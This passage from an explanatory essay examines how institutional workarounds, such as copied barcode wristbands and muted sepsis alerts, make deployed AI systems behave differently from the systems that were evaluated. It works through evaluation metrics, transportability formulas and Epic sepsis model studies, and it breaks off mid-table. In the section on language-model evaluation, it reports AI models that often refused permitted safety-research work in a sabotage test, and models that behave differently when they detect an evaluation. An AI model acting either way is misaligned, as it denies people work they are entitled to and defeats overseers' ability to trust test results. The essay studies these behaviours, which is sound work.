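# How institutional workarounds make deployed AI behave differently from the AI that was evaluated

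## What is evaluated, what is deployed and what counts as a workaround

A workaround is a departure from the intended way of using a system, which staff or their organisation make to get work done despite an obstacle. A well-documented example that doesn't involve AI comes from hospitals, where nurses use handheld scanners to prevent medication errors. The nurse scans the barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer raises an alert if they don't match. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008), a study of five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006, found nurses scanning copies of the wristband instead. The copies were kept on doorjambs, carts and clipboards, and some nurses wore several on a sleeve. One reason, Koppel said in Today's Hospitalist's *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety*, is that no nurse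 is going to push an 87-year-old patient to a refrigerator two floors away to scan the drug and wristband together.

The scanner still works as it did when the manufacturer tested it and still raises an alert when the drug does not match the barcode, but nobody has checked the patient's identity.

An AI system's pre-deployment evidence is the results of all the tests done before it is used on real cases. After that, a hospital may mute some of its sepsis alerts, caseworkers may set aside a child-welfare risk score, or doctors may use AI tools that their employer never endorsed. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* reports that two-thirds of doctors at one institution used such tools. Someone then has to judge how far the test results still hold under the new conditions, which is the question of transfer.

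### Workarounds and their neighbours

In *Theory of Workarounds*, Alter (2014) drew on some 300 articles to build a general account. Alter defines a workaround broadly, as "a goal-driven adaptation, improvisation, or other change" to an existing way of working, which people make to get past something they see as standing between them and their goals. A workaround requires an established process or policy, a goal, an apparent obstacle, and someone able to devise and carry out a way past it. The obstacle need not be real; Alter mentions computer users who did not know where to record credit card details and typed them into a field meant for something else.

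The definition excludes accidents, mistakes, formal projects to redesign the work, and attacks by outsiders. It includes a good deal of misconduct, such as doctors choosing a more serious diagnosis because it pays better. The narrower sense, which covers only departures meant to get the work done, is more practical for judging an evaluated system because fraud calls for a different kind of investigation.

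Koppel and colleagues sorted their 15 types of workaround by form. In seven, staff skip a step; in one, they do the steps out of order (recording a dose before the patient has swallowed it); and in seven, they add or change a step, as with the copied wristbands. Alter sorted workarounds by purpose, such as making up for missing software functions, getting past an obstacle built into a routine, substituting for absent staff or equipment, preventing a mishap, or keeping up an appearance of compliance. The form shows which part of the tested procedure is missing, and so which test results are in doubt. The purpose matters more for deciding what to do about the workaround.

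An override is a decision to dismiss an alert or depart from a system's recommendation, and many systems allow it. The barcode software let a nurse give a drug without a confirming scan after entering a reason, such as a torn label. Nurses did this for 10.3% of the roughly 308,000 drug administrations that Koppel and colleagues analysed. A nurse who overrides because the label is torn is using the system as its designers intended. But an override can also be a workaround, as when some nurses used it to skip the second nurse's check on high-risk drugs.

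Override logs therefore give a poor count of workarounds. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) observed nurses at four Dutch hospitals and recorded at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 administrations. This figure and Koppel's do not show a trend, because they come from different hospitals and years and measure different things. Scanning a copied wristband, for example, is a workaround that may not produce an override. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that researchers use the word for different things, so it is worth checking what any published rate includes.

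Developers usually state an intended use, meaning the users, cases, settings and human role for which they built the system. A hospital committee may raise an alert threshold within the range the developer allows, and this local tuning is not a workaround. If the committee goes outside that range to quiet complaints from the wards, that is a workaround by the organisation itself. Malicious misuse is a separate category because the person means to do harm or to defeat the system's purpose; Koppel and colleagues found no malice in any of the workarounds they identified. Cases sometimes also drift away from those in the tests while staff use the system as intended, for example because the patients get older or a new clinic starts referring sicker people. Permitted tuning and drift can weaken the evidence as badly as any workaround, but telling staff to follow the procedure will not repair it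 because they are already following it.

### The model and the system around it

People use "AI behaviour" to mean the model's output for a given input, such as a score, a label, a paragraph or a command to another program. They also use it to mean what happens to the patient or client as a combined result of the model, the staff and the procedure. Alter calls this combination a work system, in which people and machines together produce something for a customer. Many pre-deployment tests examine only the model, but an organisation always deploys a work system.

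*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, attributes more failures to poor implementation than to weak models. A sound prediction can arrive too late to act on, or the alert can fire so often that clinicians start to ignore it.

Deployed behaviour can differ from tested behaviour even when the model's outputs do not change. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of a sepsis model's alerts in 2023. Even an accurate alert cannot change a patient's treatment if nobody acts on it.

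The outputs can also change because the inputs or the configuration have changed. Configuration means a model's threshold, prompt, tools, permissions and further training, and the human steps before and after it. Mirugwe describes software that examines photographs of the retina for signs of disease. It detected 87% of cases in validation, but between 60% and 80% in public clinics in northern India, where in the worst results it correctly cleared only 14% of people without the disease. Part of the reason was that the clinics used cameras that don't require dilating the pupil, which produced poorer images than those in the validation set.

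Workarounds can also change a model's inputs, sometimes well before the data reach the model. Alter cites insurance call-centre staff who typed dummy data into compulsory fields to reach the screen with the price. Koppel and colleagues found nurses recording a full dose after giving only part of one. Any model that later uses those records receives false inputs, even though nobody has changed the model.

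In a more recent case, the workaround changed the data the AI received. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a university project to let non-technical staff question a log of staff-development spending through Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The log would exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the model could take in at once. One of the researchers made the tool usable by writing a script that joined and summarised the data, then giving Copilot the summaries. Copilot's answers now depended on what the script kept and discarded, which no general test of Copilot could have covered. The script was also outside the university's official governance. This is one insider's account of one project, but the arrangement is easy to reproduce wherever an assistant cannot handle the data people want to ask about.

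### How evaluators test a predictive model

A predictive model gives each case a score. Before the model is used, developers typically test it by running it on past records they kept out of the training data and comparing its scores with the known outcomes. To illustrate the usual measures with invented figures, suppose a model scores 1,000 patients for the risk of a serious infection, and 50 of them later develop it.

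| Score | Develop the infection | Do not develop it | All patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 25 | 38 | 63 |
| Middle | 15 | 152 | 167 |
| Low | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The threshold is the score at which the system raises an alert. If the hospital sets it at the bottom of the middle band, 230 patients trigger an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the infection whom the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the infection whom the system does not flag, here 760 of 950, also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 230, or 17%. Roughly five in every six alerts are false, even though the model is right about 80% of each group, because patients without the infection far outnumber those with it.

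Raising the threshold to the high band cuts the number of alerts to 63 and increases the positive predictive value to 40% and specificity to 96%. But sensitivity drops to 50%, so 25 infected patients get no alert, compared with 10 before.

The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the infection has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. The 50 infected and 950 uninfected patients make 47,500 pairs. Each of the 25 infected patients in the high band outranks 912 uninfected patients and ties with 38. Each of the 15 in the middle band outranks 760 and ties with 152, and each of the 10 in the low band outranks none and ties with 760. The total is 39,615 out of 47,500, which gives an AUC of 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5.

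An AUC is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to how a model will work on a ward. It stays at 0.83 whether the hospital sends 63 alerts or 230, and whether or not anybody reads them. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the infection is among the patients. At a second hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop the infection, the same 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would produce 8 true alerts and 198 false ones, a positive predictive value of under 4%.

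These figures also leave out how staff respond to the alerts. If nurses at the first hospital act on a random half of the 230 alerts, they reach about 20 of the infected patients through the system. The model's sensitivity is still 80%, but the combined sensitivity of the model and nurses is 40%. Nurses who are good at picking out the alerts that matter would miss fewer infected patients than that, and might save a great deal of time. The developer's test data cannot show whether nurses are choosing alerts well or at random.

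### How evaluators test a language model

A language model produces text and, when it has tools, actions, so there is often no recorded outcome to check its output against. Evaluators write tasks or scenarios, run the model on them and score its behavior using fixed rules, human judges or a second model. Capability evaluations test whether the model can do a task, while alignment evaluations test whether it acts as its developer and users intend, including when it could do otherwise.

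In one such test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put four leading models in the role of coding assistant inside an AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It confirmed no instances of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage with safety research. Open refusal is much less worrying than sabotage, but a laboratory that relied on those assistants would still not have got the work it asked for.

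A model's account of what it would do is weak evidence, so evaluators try to create situations where it has to act. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests 24 models in 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and pressure that mounts over several turns. The scenarios cover honesty, safety, robustness, manipulation, scheming and corrigibility, which is a model's willingness to accept correction. Most of the models showed consistent weaknesses, and even the best had gaps in particular categories.

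A capability score cannot replace this kind of test. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compared 14 models on a shopping task that all could do about equally well. The models differed almost threefold in how well they identified the task the user wanted done. On two other sets of tasks, where capability did vary, 39% of the variation in alignment was independent of capability, although the statistical support was weaker for one set.

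Alignment results also depend on the test conditions. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that evaluators infer a general property from a finite number of interactions under a specified protocol. An organisation that writes its own prompt or connects new tools is using the model outside that protocol. Results may not hold even when the configuration is unchanged. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

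### Why organisations work around systems

The link between time pressure and workarounds is among the best quantified. In the Dutch hospitals, van der Veen and colleagues found that the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when there were six or more patients per nurse as when there were five or fewer. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 10.8) and the study was observational. Still, a nurse's years of experience made no significant difference, which suggests that the cause is workload rather than beginners' carelessness.

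False alarms lead people to switch warnings off. Alter describes an AT&T switching station that handled telecommunications for New York's airports, where people had disabled warnings about battery power because of false alarms. The missing warnings were one of many reasons a manageable power failure grounded flights for 85,000 passengers.

Often the software lacks a function that the work requires. For *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems*, Doctor, Hennrich and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 hospital staff in Germany and the United States. Some had built their own spreadsheet to track rehabilitation requests because the hospital's system could not show each request's progress. Others switched to paper at night, when there was little technical support.

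Targets produce a subtler kind of workaround. Alter describes social workers at a children's service agency who were under pressure to complete cases on time but also wanted to serve their clients well. They logged some cases as completed while holding them for further review. The figures looked good to managers, but anyone who later trained or tested a model on those records would have counted unfinished cases as complete.

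Fear of blame and liability works in a similar way. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) observed nurses using electronic medication charts at two Australian hospitals. One hospital displayed an overdue-medication alert beside the patient's name when anyone opened the ward list, and colleagues could work out whose patient it was. Nurses there spoke of stress and failure. At the other hospital, the alert appeared only inside the patient's chart, a team shared the work, and nurses generally took the alert as a simple reminder. One recorded workaround was to mark a late dose as "delayed", which removed the alert. The hospitals also used different software and staffing models, so the display alone may not explain the contrast. Nurses also said that management tacitly expected them to break certain rules but would not support them if something went wrong. People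 in that position have good reason to keep a workaround out of the record.

Some workarounds make care safer. Nurses in the Australian study left the computer at the door of isolation rooms to avoid carrying resistant bacteria from bed to bed. They knew that this raised the risk of a medication error, and some had a colleague stand in the doorway and read the chart aloud. Other workarounds correct for the tool's errors. Alter cites engineering analysts who knew from experience that their software, used as instructed, gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so they entered the temperature coefficients as though the fluids were cold.

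## Listing what the pre-deployment evidence assumed

The first step in judging whether test results hold at a particular site is to list in writing the conditions behind each result. Eight conditions cover most cases. The table shows them for a hypothetical alert that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Condition | Entry for the invented alert | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
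| Population | Adults at two city teaching hospitals, 5% of whom developed sepsis | Validation paper |
| Input data | Vital signs that nurses enter within 15 minutes; results from the hospital's own laboratory | Validation paper |
| Timing | A new score every hour; an alert counts as correct only if it comes before the first antibiotic order | Validation paper |
| Threshold | Alert at a score of 0.6 or above | Instructions for use |
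| Who sees the output | The patient's own nurse, as a pop-up | Instructions for use |
| What they should do | Open the alert, examine the patient and call a doctor within 30 minutes | Instructions for use |
| Rest of the configuration | Version 3.1, with no muting | Instructions for use, or the system card for a language model |
| Outcome measured | Sepsis, as two doctors judged it from the patient's chart | Validation paper |

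Each result needs its own list of assumptions, because results for the same product depend on different conditions. Raising the threshold changes the alert's sensitivity and positive predictive value but not its AUC, and none of the three depends on who sees the alert. A hospital that sends alerts to a central team instead of the bedside nurse can therefore still rely on the accuracy figures, but not on a trial in which bedside alerts led to faster treatment, because the trial didn't test that arrangement.

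Language models need the same kind of list. A company that connects a model from the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests to a payroll system has changed several of the conditions on that list.

### Finding the conditions and dealing with gaps

The validation paper, in which the developer or outside researchers report the accuracy test, usually describes the patients, the data and the outcome. The product's instructions for use state its intended use. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the system card, in which the developer describes its tests and the model's known limits.

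System cards are uneven, partly because of commercial incentives. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors information to use against it, while a firm that discloses little avoids that risk. Nobody verifies these voluntary disclosures, so a short list of limitations doesn't indicate a better model. The paper also notes that model evaluations leave out who uses a system, for what purpose and under what oversight, so in a list of what the evidence assumed, the entries about people are the most likely to be blank.

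American hospitals are about to lose a useful source of information about predictive tools. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers such a tool has had to provide 31 facts about the tool, including its intended population, training data, validation and known limits. A federal rule revising the certification programme, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ends this requirement on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The agency argued that clinicians rarely opened these summaries during care and that compliance discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the main readers were hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety teams, the people most likely to compile a list like the one above.

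A hospital can still get the information by requiring it in the purchase contract, and Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for it again with every model update. Some gaps are easier to fill locally. The software's settings screen shows the current threshold, and a week of records shows how late nurses enter vital signs. To find out who actually reads the output, the hospital has to talk to staff. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, observe that automated searches of policies and logs can suggest topics to investigate, but that informal workarounds and time pressure are usually discovered only by talking to the people doing the work.

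If a condition is still unknown, the evaluator should list it as "unknown" and treat it as a possible difference between the test and the site. Leaving it off the list amounts to assuming that the condition is the same in both.

### From the output to the result

A correct alert helps a patient only if several things happen afterwards. Suppose 100 patients at a hospital have sepsis. The figures in this table are invented.

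| Step | Share who pass this step | Patients remaining | Source of the figure |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The system flags the patient in time | 60% | 60 | Accuracy study |
| The alert appears on a screen | 80% | 48 | Software log |
| Staff open the alert | 50% | 24 | Software log |
| Staff act on the alert | 50% | 12 | Treatment orders and notes |

So 12 patients benefit, assuming the treatment helps everyone who gets it. The usual accuracy study measures only the first step, and may measure even that poorly if it counts alerts that arrived after a doctor had started treatment.

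The table also helps in deciding what to fix. A new model that flagged 80 of the 100 patients would raise the final number from 12 to 16. Keeping the original model but getting staff to open three-quarters of its alerts would raise it to 18. These calculations assume that one step can change without affecting the others, but often it can't. If the new model catches 80 patients by sending many more false alerts, staff will probably open a smaller share of them.

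The alert may make a difference to even fewer than 12 patients. If doctors would have treated five of those 12 anyway, it made a difference to only seven. Finding out how many patients doctors would have treated anyway requires a comparison with similar patients whose nurses saw no alert.

In practice the human steps vary a great deal. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee and Alvero (2026) report a randomised field experiment in selective college admissions. Models that are about equally accurate overall can give the same applicant different predictions, so the researchers tested whether a more or less favourable prediction changed the decision, and found that it made little difference. A modest improvement in a model's accuracy would probably have changed few admissions decisions there.

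Reviewers had much more effect in a Medicare pilot that uses AI to assess requests for treatment. Nonalgorithmic describes records showing that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. A test of the AI alone would have given a poor estimate of how many patients got their treatment approved.

The skill and number of the staff also matter. In a trial of algorithm-assisted college advising, graduation and credit accumulation improved at Georgia State University. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) attributes part of that success to advisers who could mediate skilfully between the system and the students. It predicts that colleges are unlikely to see the same benefit if they don't adopt the full advising protocol or if they buy the tool to save money on advisers. For a college considering the tool, the list should include the number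 of students per adviser as well as the model version.

### Carrying a result to a new site

Sometimes a site differs from the test in a way that arithmetic can correct. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is legitimate, in what they call transportability theory. Their first example is a treatment that researchers have tried in Los Angeles and want to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and average those results using New York's mix of ages:

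`P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)`

Here `y` is the outcome, and `do(x)` means that someone sets the treatment to `x`, as in an experiment, instead of letting people choose it. The characteristic that differs is `z`, in this case age. `P` refers to the place where the trial happened and `P*` to the new place. `Σz` means adding up over all values of `z`.

The same method works for an alert. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hospital A runs a trial of the sepsis alert. With the alert on, 60% of sepsis patients in the emergency department and 30% of those on the wards get antibiotics within an hour. A's sepsis patients are split equally between the two settings, so its overall figure is 45%. At hospital B, only 20% are in the emergency department and the rest are on the wards, so the formula gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 36%. Repeating the calculation for patients without the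 alert and subtracting the result from 36% gives the alert's predicted effect at B.

The calculation assumes that patients in the same department do equally well at both hospitals. Pearl and Bareinboim stress that data on `z` alone can't establish this. In their second example, researchers know people's language skills but not their ages, and average skill differs between the two cities. The records could look identical whether New Yorkers are older or are the same age but learn languages earlier. In the first case, the researchers may need to adjust for the difference in skill, but in the second, adjusting would introduce an error.

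Hospitals face a similar problem with recorded severity. Hospital B's records may show sicker patients because its patients are sicker, or because its doctors choose more serious diagnoses that pay better, as in Alter's example. Reweighting by recorded severity could help in the first case but would do harm in the second, so somebody has to find out how B's doctors choose codes.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that measured characteristics often explain little of the difference between sites. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which these characteristics accounted for less than 10% of the discrepancies, and its own analysis also finds that they explain too little. However, it argues that differences in these characteristics can still help predict how well a result will generalise. Adjusting for the patient mix is worth doing when assessing an AI system, but it shouldn't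 provide much reassurance by itself.

### When staff respond differently

A workaround can make the formula's prediction wrong even when the patient mix is fully known. Suppose the ward nurses at B, who have more patients each, have started clearing alerts in batches at the end of the shift. At A, staff acted on 40% of ward alerts. Of the patients whose alerts they acted on, 60% got antibiotics within the hour, compared with 10% of the others, which gives the 30% in A's trial. At B, staff act on only 10% of ward alerts. If everything else is the same, the ward figure falls to 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 15%, and B's overall figure is 24%. The formula still predicts 36%, because it doesn't account for what nurses do.

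Pearl and Bareinboim deal with this kind of problem in their third example, where the variable that differs lies between the treatment and the outcome. Theirs is a biological marker that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the disease. Staff response occupies the same position between an alert and a patient's treatment. If `m` records whether staff acted on the alert, the corrected formula is:

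`P*(y|do(x)) = Σz Σm P(y|do(x), z, m) P*(m|do(x), z) P*(z)`

The last term is B's patient mix, which comes from its ordinary records. The middle term is how often B's staff act on alerts in each department. B can measure this only once staff can see the alerts, so it needs a small live pilot rather than a silent run, in which the system scores real patients without showing anyone the scores. The first term has to come from A's trial, and A must have recorded which alerts its staff acted on. If A published only an accuracy study, B can't use this formula, whatever data it collects, and would have to measure the alert's effect itself.

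The repair also assumes that acting on an alert does as much good at B as at A for patients in the same department. This could easily be wrong. B's nurses might choose which 10% of alerts to act on by picking patients who already look very ill, and those patients may get antibiotics quickly with or without the alert. B could record how ill each patient looked before the alert and include that in the calculation, or directly compare wards with and without the alert.

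Another paper by Bareinboim and Pearl, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), gives a complete procedure for deciding whether any valid formula exists. The analyst first draws a diagram of what affects what and marks every place where the two sites might differ. With too many marks, the trial at A contributes nothing, and with too few, the procedure returns a wrong formula. The procedure can't detect differences such as nurses clearing alerts in batches, so the analyst has to know about them before drawing the diagram.

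Staff can also respond differently depending on how the researchers ran the original trial. In a Wisconsin study of a risk score for bail decisions, a single judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) examines what happens if seeing the score more often makes a judge more inclined to follow it.

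Suppose that following the score every time would raise a judge's detention rate by 10 percentage points, and that the judge's chance of following it is 20% plus 40% times the share of cases in which the judge sees it. In a trial that shows the score in half the cases, that chance is 40%, so the measured effect is 4 points. When the court adopts the score for every case, the chance rises to 60% and the effect to 6 points. These numbers are invented, but the relationship comes from Raji and Liu's model.

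A trial can also overstate a score's effect. If a judge can respond to only so many high-risk warnings, using the score in every case will produce more warnings than the trial did, and the judge will follow each one less readily. In simulations using the Wisconsin data, Raji and Liu found that changing how often judges saw the score altered its estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but made little difference for white men. They assumed how judges would react, and they acknowledge that evidence on overload is mixed, since overworked people sometimes rely more on recommendations. Still, the list should record how often people in the trial saw the output and how many warnings they received.

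### Context specification and institutional readiness

Two proposals from 2026 offer organised ways to collect the information about people and institutions that validation papers omit. Holmes and colleagues call theirs context specification. An organisation interviews the people who will use the system, answer for it or be affected by it, and reviews its own policies and logs. It then turns general worries into things that can be observed. The results go into a short Context Brief, which describes the workflow, the pressures on staff, the likely routes from the system's output to real consequences, and what nobody yet knows. The brief also separates questions that a computer test can answer from those that require watching people at work. *CIRCLE* (2026), a wider framework for evaluating AI in use, has context specification as its first stage and continuous monitoring in a later one.

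Their example is a hypothetical railway company that wants software to rank applicants for controller jobs, with a chatbot to answer questions about candidates. The brief describes recruiters who are under heavy time pressure and increasingly trust the top-ranked names. Its open questions include how often recruiters override the ranking, whether anyone records the overrides, and whether recruiters read the chatbot's summary before the application itself. An accuracy test of the ranking model would answer none of these questions. The authors say the method still needs to be tried in real deployments.

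Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, ask whether an institution is ready to use a particular system at a particular scale. They look at five things:

- whether approvals, training and daily work fit the system
- whether the institution can get representative data
- whether qualified people are available to review outputs and take referrals
- whether there is money after the pilot
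- whether the legal position is clear

A serious gap may stop the project, while a smaller one may limit it to a pilot. The authors give no overall score because they don't think their evidence supports one.

That evidence comes from two projects in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs to identify those who may need a health referral. The team had an early model within two months, but getting access to additional schools took over six months longer, and the system has reached only about a dozen schools. The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulty. Before it could expand, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see the risk scores, a check against existing screening methods, protection against stigmatising labels, and a formal referral route. In both projects, the obstacles to wider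 use were mainly institutional.

Neither proposal comes with evidence that it predicts results in use better than a validation paper does. Legara and colleagues derived their five dimensions from the same two projects they use to illustrate them, so those projects can't also test the dimensions. Neither project had yet been broadly deployed, and the paper does not compare predicted with actual results for the children. They say that this is not a validated predictive study and that independent teams need to repeat the work in other sectors and countries.

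A proper test would take a few dozen planned deployments and have two groups of assessors forecast the results, one from the validation papers alone and the other with a Context Brief or readiness review as well. Researchers would later compare both sets of forecasts with what happened. Until someone does this, the two methods are worth using because they bring out facts an evaluator needs, such as whether anyone is available to act on a referral. But a completed review is not proof that the validation results will hold.

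### Workarounds that nobody foresaw

One objection is that no list can anticipate what staff will do. A hospital committee would probably not predict that nurses would wear copies of patients' wristbands on their sleeves.

The committee needed to write down that the safety check works only if the nurse scans a wristband on the patient's own wrist. It could have done this without predicting the copied wristbands, and there are far fewer such conditions than ways to break them. Copied wristbands break this one, and so would a spare set in a drawer or a method nobody has thought of yet.

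The list also limits how much work a change creates. If the population, input data or timing changes, the hospital needs a new accuracy test on its own records. If the threshold changes, the hospital needs only a recalculation, provided it has kept the scores and outcomes. If different people see the output, or people use it differently, the accuracy figures remain valid, but the hospital should measure the response again. If the model version, prompt or tools change, the hospital needs to repeat the tests of the model's behaviour that the change could affect. If the hospital changes its definition of sepsis, it must recalculate old and new results in the same way before comparing them.

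The objection is still partly right, because people often leave out conditions that seem too obvious to mention. A list is also useless if nobody notices that a condition has changed, and staff who fear blame may hide the change. Each condition therefore needs a named person who checks it at set intervals. The hospital should also track at least one result that matters to patients, such as the time from the first signs of sepsis to antibiotics, since that can get worse while every condition on the list still appears to hold.

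## Retesting a sepsis alert under the hospital's own settings

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. The early symptoms are vague, yet *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Hospitals therefore want software that identifies patients with sepsis before a doctor or nurse notices anything wrong.

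The most widely used tool of this kind in the United States is the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with the health-record software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, medication and other data from the patient's record to produce a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. The software shows an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. A patient who stays for two days gets about 190 scores, so an evaluator must decide which ones to count before measuring the model's accuracy.

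### The first version

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on close to 40,000 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they used, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

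In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic and the researchers were measuring different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had studied a question less useful to a hospital.

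A second Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues in 2024, looked more closely at timing in the records of 77,000 adults. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay. It dropped to 0.62 when the researchers counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect what clinicians already believe, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. When a doctor orders a culture or starts antibiotics, the record shows it, and the model can raise its score in response. That makes the model look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

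*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the alert as staff received it at two county emergency departments in Houston. The alert appeared only if the score had reached 6 and somebody opened the patient's chart. It appeared in 7,183 of 145,885 visits in 2023, and sepsis began within six hours in 550 of those, a positive predictive value of 7.6%. For half of the patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had started, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

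Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that fired at random. It was much worse at finding sepsis, with a sensitivity of 1.3% against 14.7% for Epic's alert. But its specificity was 95.5%, marginally better than Epic's 95.3%. Any alert that rarely fires has a high specificity because it flags few patients without sepsis, so a hospital that saw only the specificity could not have told the two alerts apart.

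Researchers at Northwell Health have since pooled 22 outside validations of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a reasonable defence of the second version, which came out in 2022, but by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second.

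### Version 2 at Tufts

The second version uses a more flexible statistical method, and a health system can retrain it on its own past patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it without local retraining at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. Between August and October 2024, the model ran silently on 31,951 hospitalisations, including emergency visits. Sepsis developed in 1,049 of them, or 3.3%. The researchers set the threshold at 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

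The first analysis used the usual method, which counts each hospitalisation once. For patients who developed sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the entire stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86, a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%.

The number of false alerts follows from these figures. The model flagged 62% of the 1,049 patients with sepsis, which is 650. It also flagged 12.4% of the 30,902 without sepsis, or about 3,830. So 650 of some 4,480 flagged patients had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 14.5%, and there were about six false alerts for every true one. The general formula is:

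`false alerts per true alert = (1 − PPV) / PPV`

With a positive predictive value (PPV) of 14.5%, this gives 0.855 / 0.145, or 5.9.

A nurse on the ward can't use the scores this way, because nobody knows in advance when sepsis will begin or which score will be the highest. The researchers therefore made a second calculation, which counts predictions instead of patients. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, which means 24 false alerts for every true one (0.96 / 0.04).

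The model, patients and scores were the same in both calculations. The per-patient method gave better figures partly because it ignored some false alerts. If a patient's score passed 25 on Monday and sepsis began on Thursday, the method discarded Monday's alert. It also used scores from an eight-hour window for patients with sepsis, but from the whole stay for the others. Half of the others left within five hours, so they had little time to reach a high score.

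A patient without sepsis whose score stays above 25 for six hours adds at least six false predictions to the per-prediction count, but software that alerts once per episode would interrupt the nurse only once. The ratio of 24 to 1 therefore counts hours at which the score was misleadingly high, while the ratio of 6 to 1 counts patients. Neither ratio shows how many pop-ups a nurse would see, because that depends on how often the software is allowed to repeat an alert.

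### How muting hides later alerts

Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for a few hours after they have checked the patient. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by suppressing all alerts for eight hours after each one. The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

An invented patient shows how this can happen. The threshold is 25, and sepsis begins at 17:00.

| Time | Score | Without muting | With eight-hour muting |
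|---|---:|---|---|
| 08:00 | 27 | Alert | Alert; muting starts |
| 09:00 | 14 | No alert | No alert |
| 11:00 | 33 | Alert, 6 hours before sepsis | Hidden |
| 14:00 | 58 | Alert, 3 hours before sepsis | Hidden |
| 16:00 | 71 | Alert, 1 hour before sepsis | Muting ends; alert |

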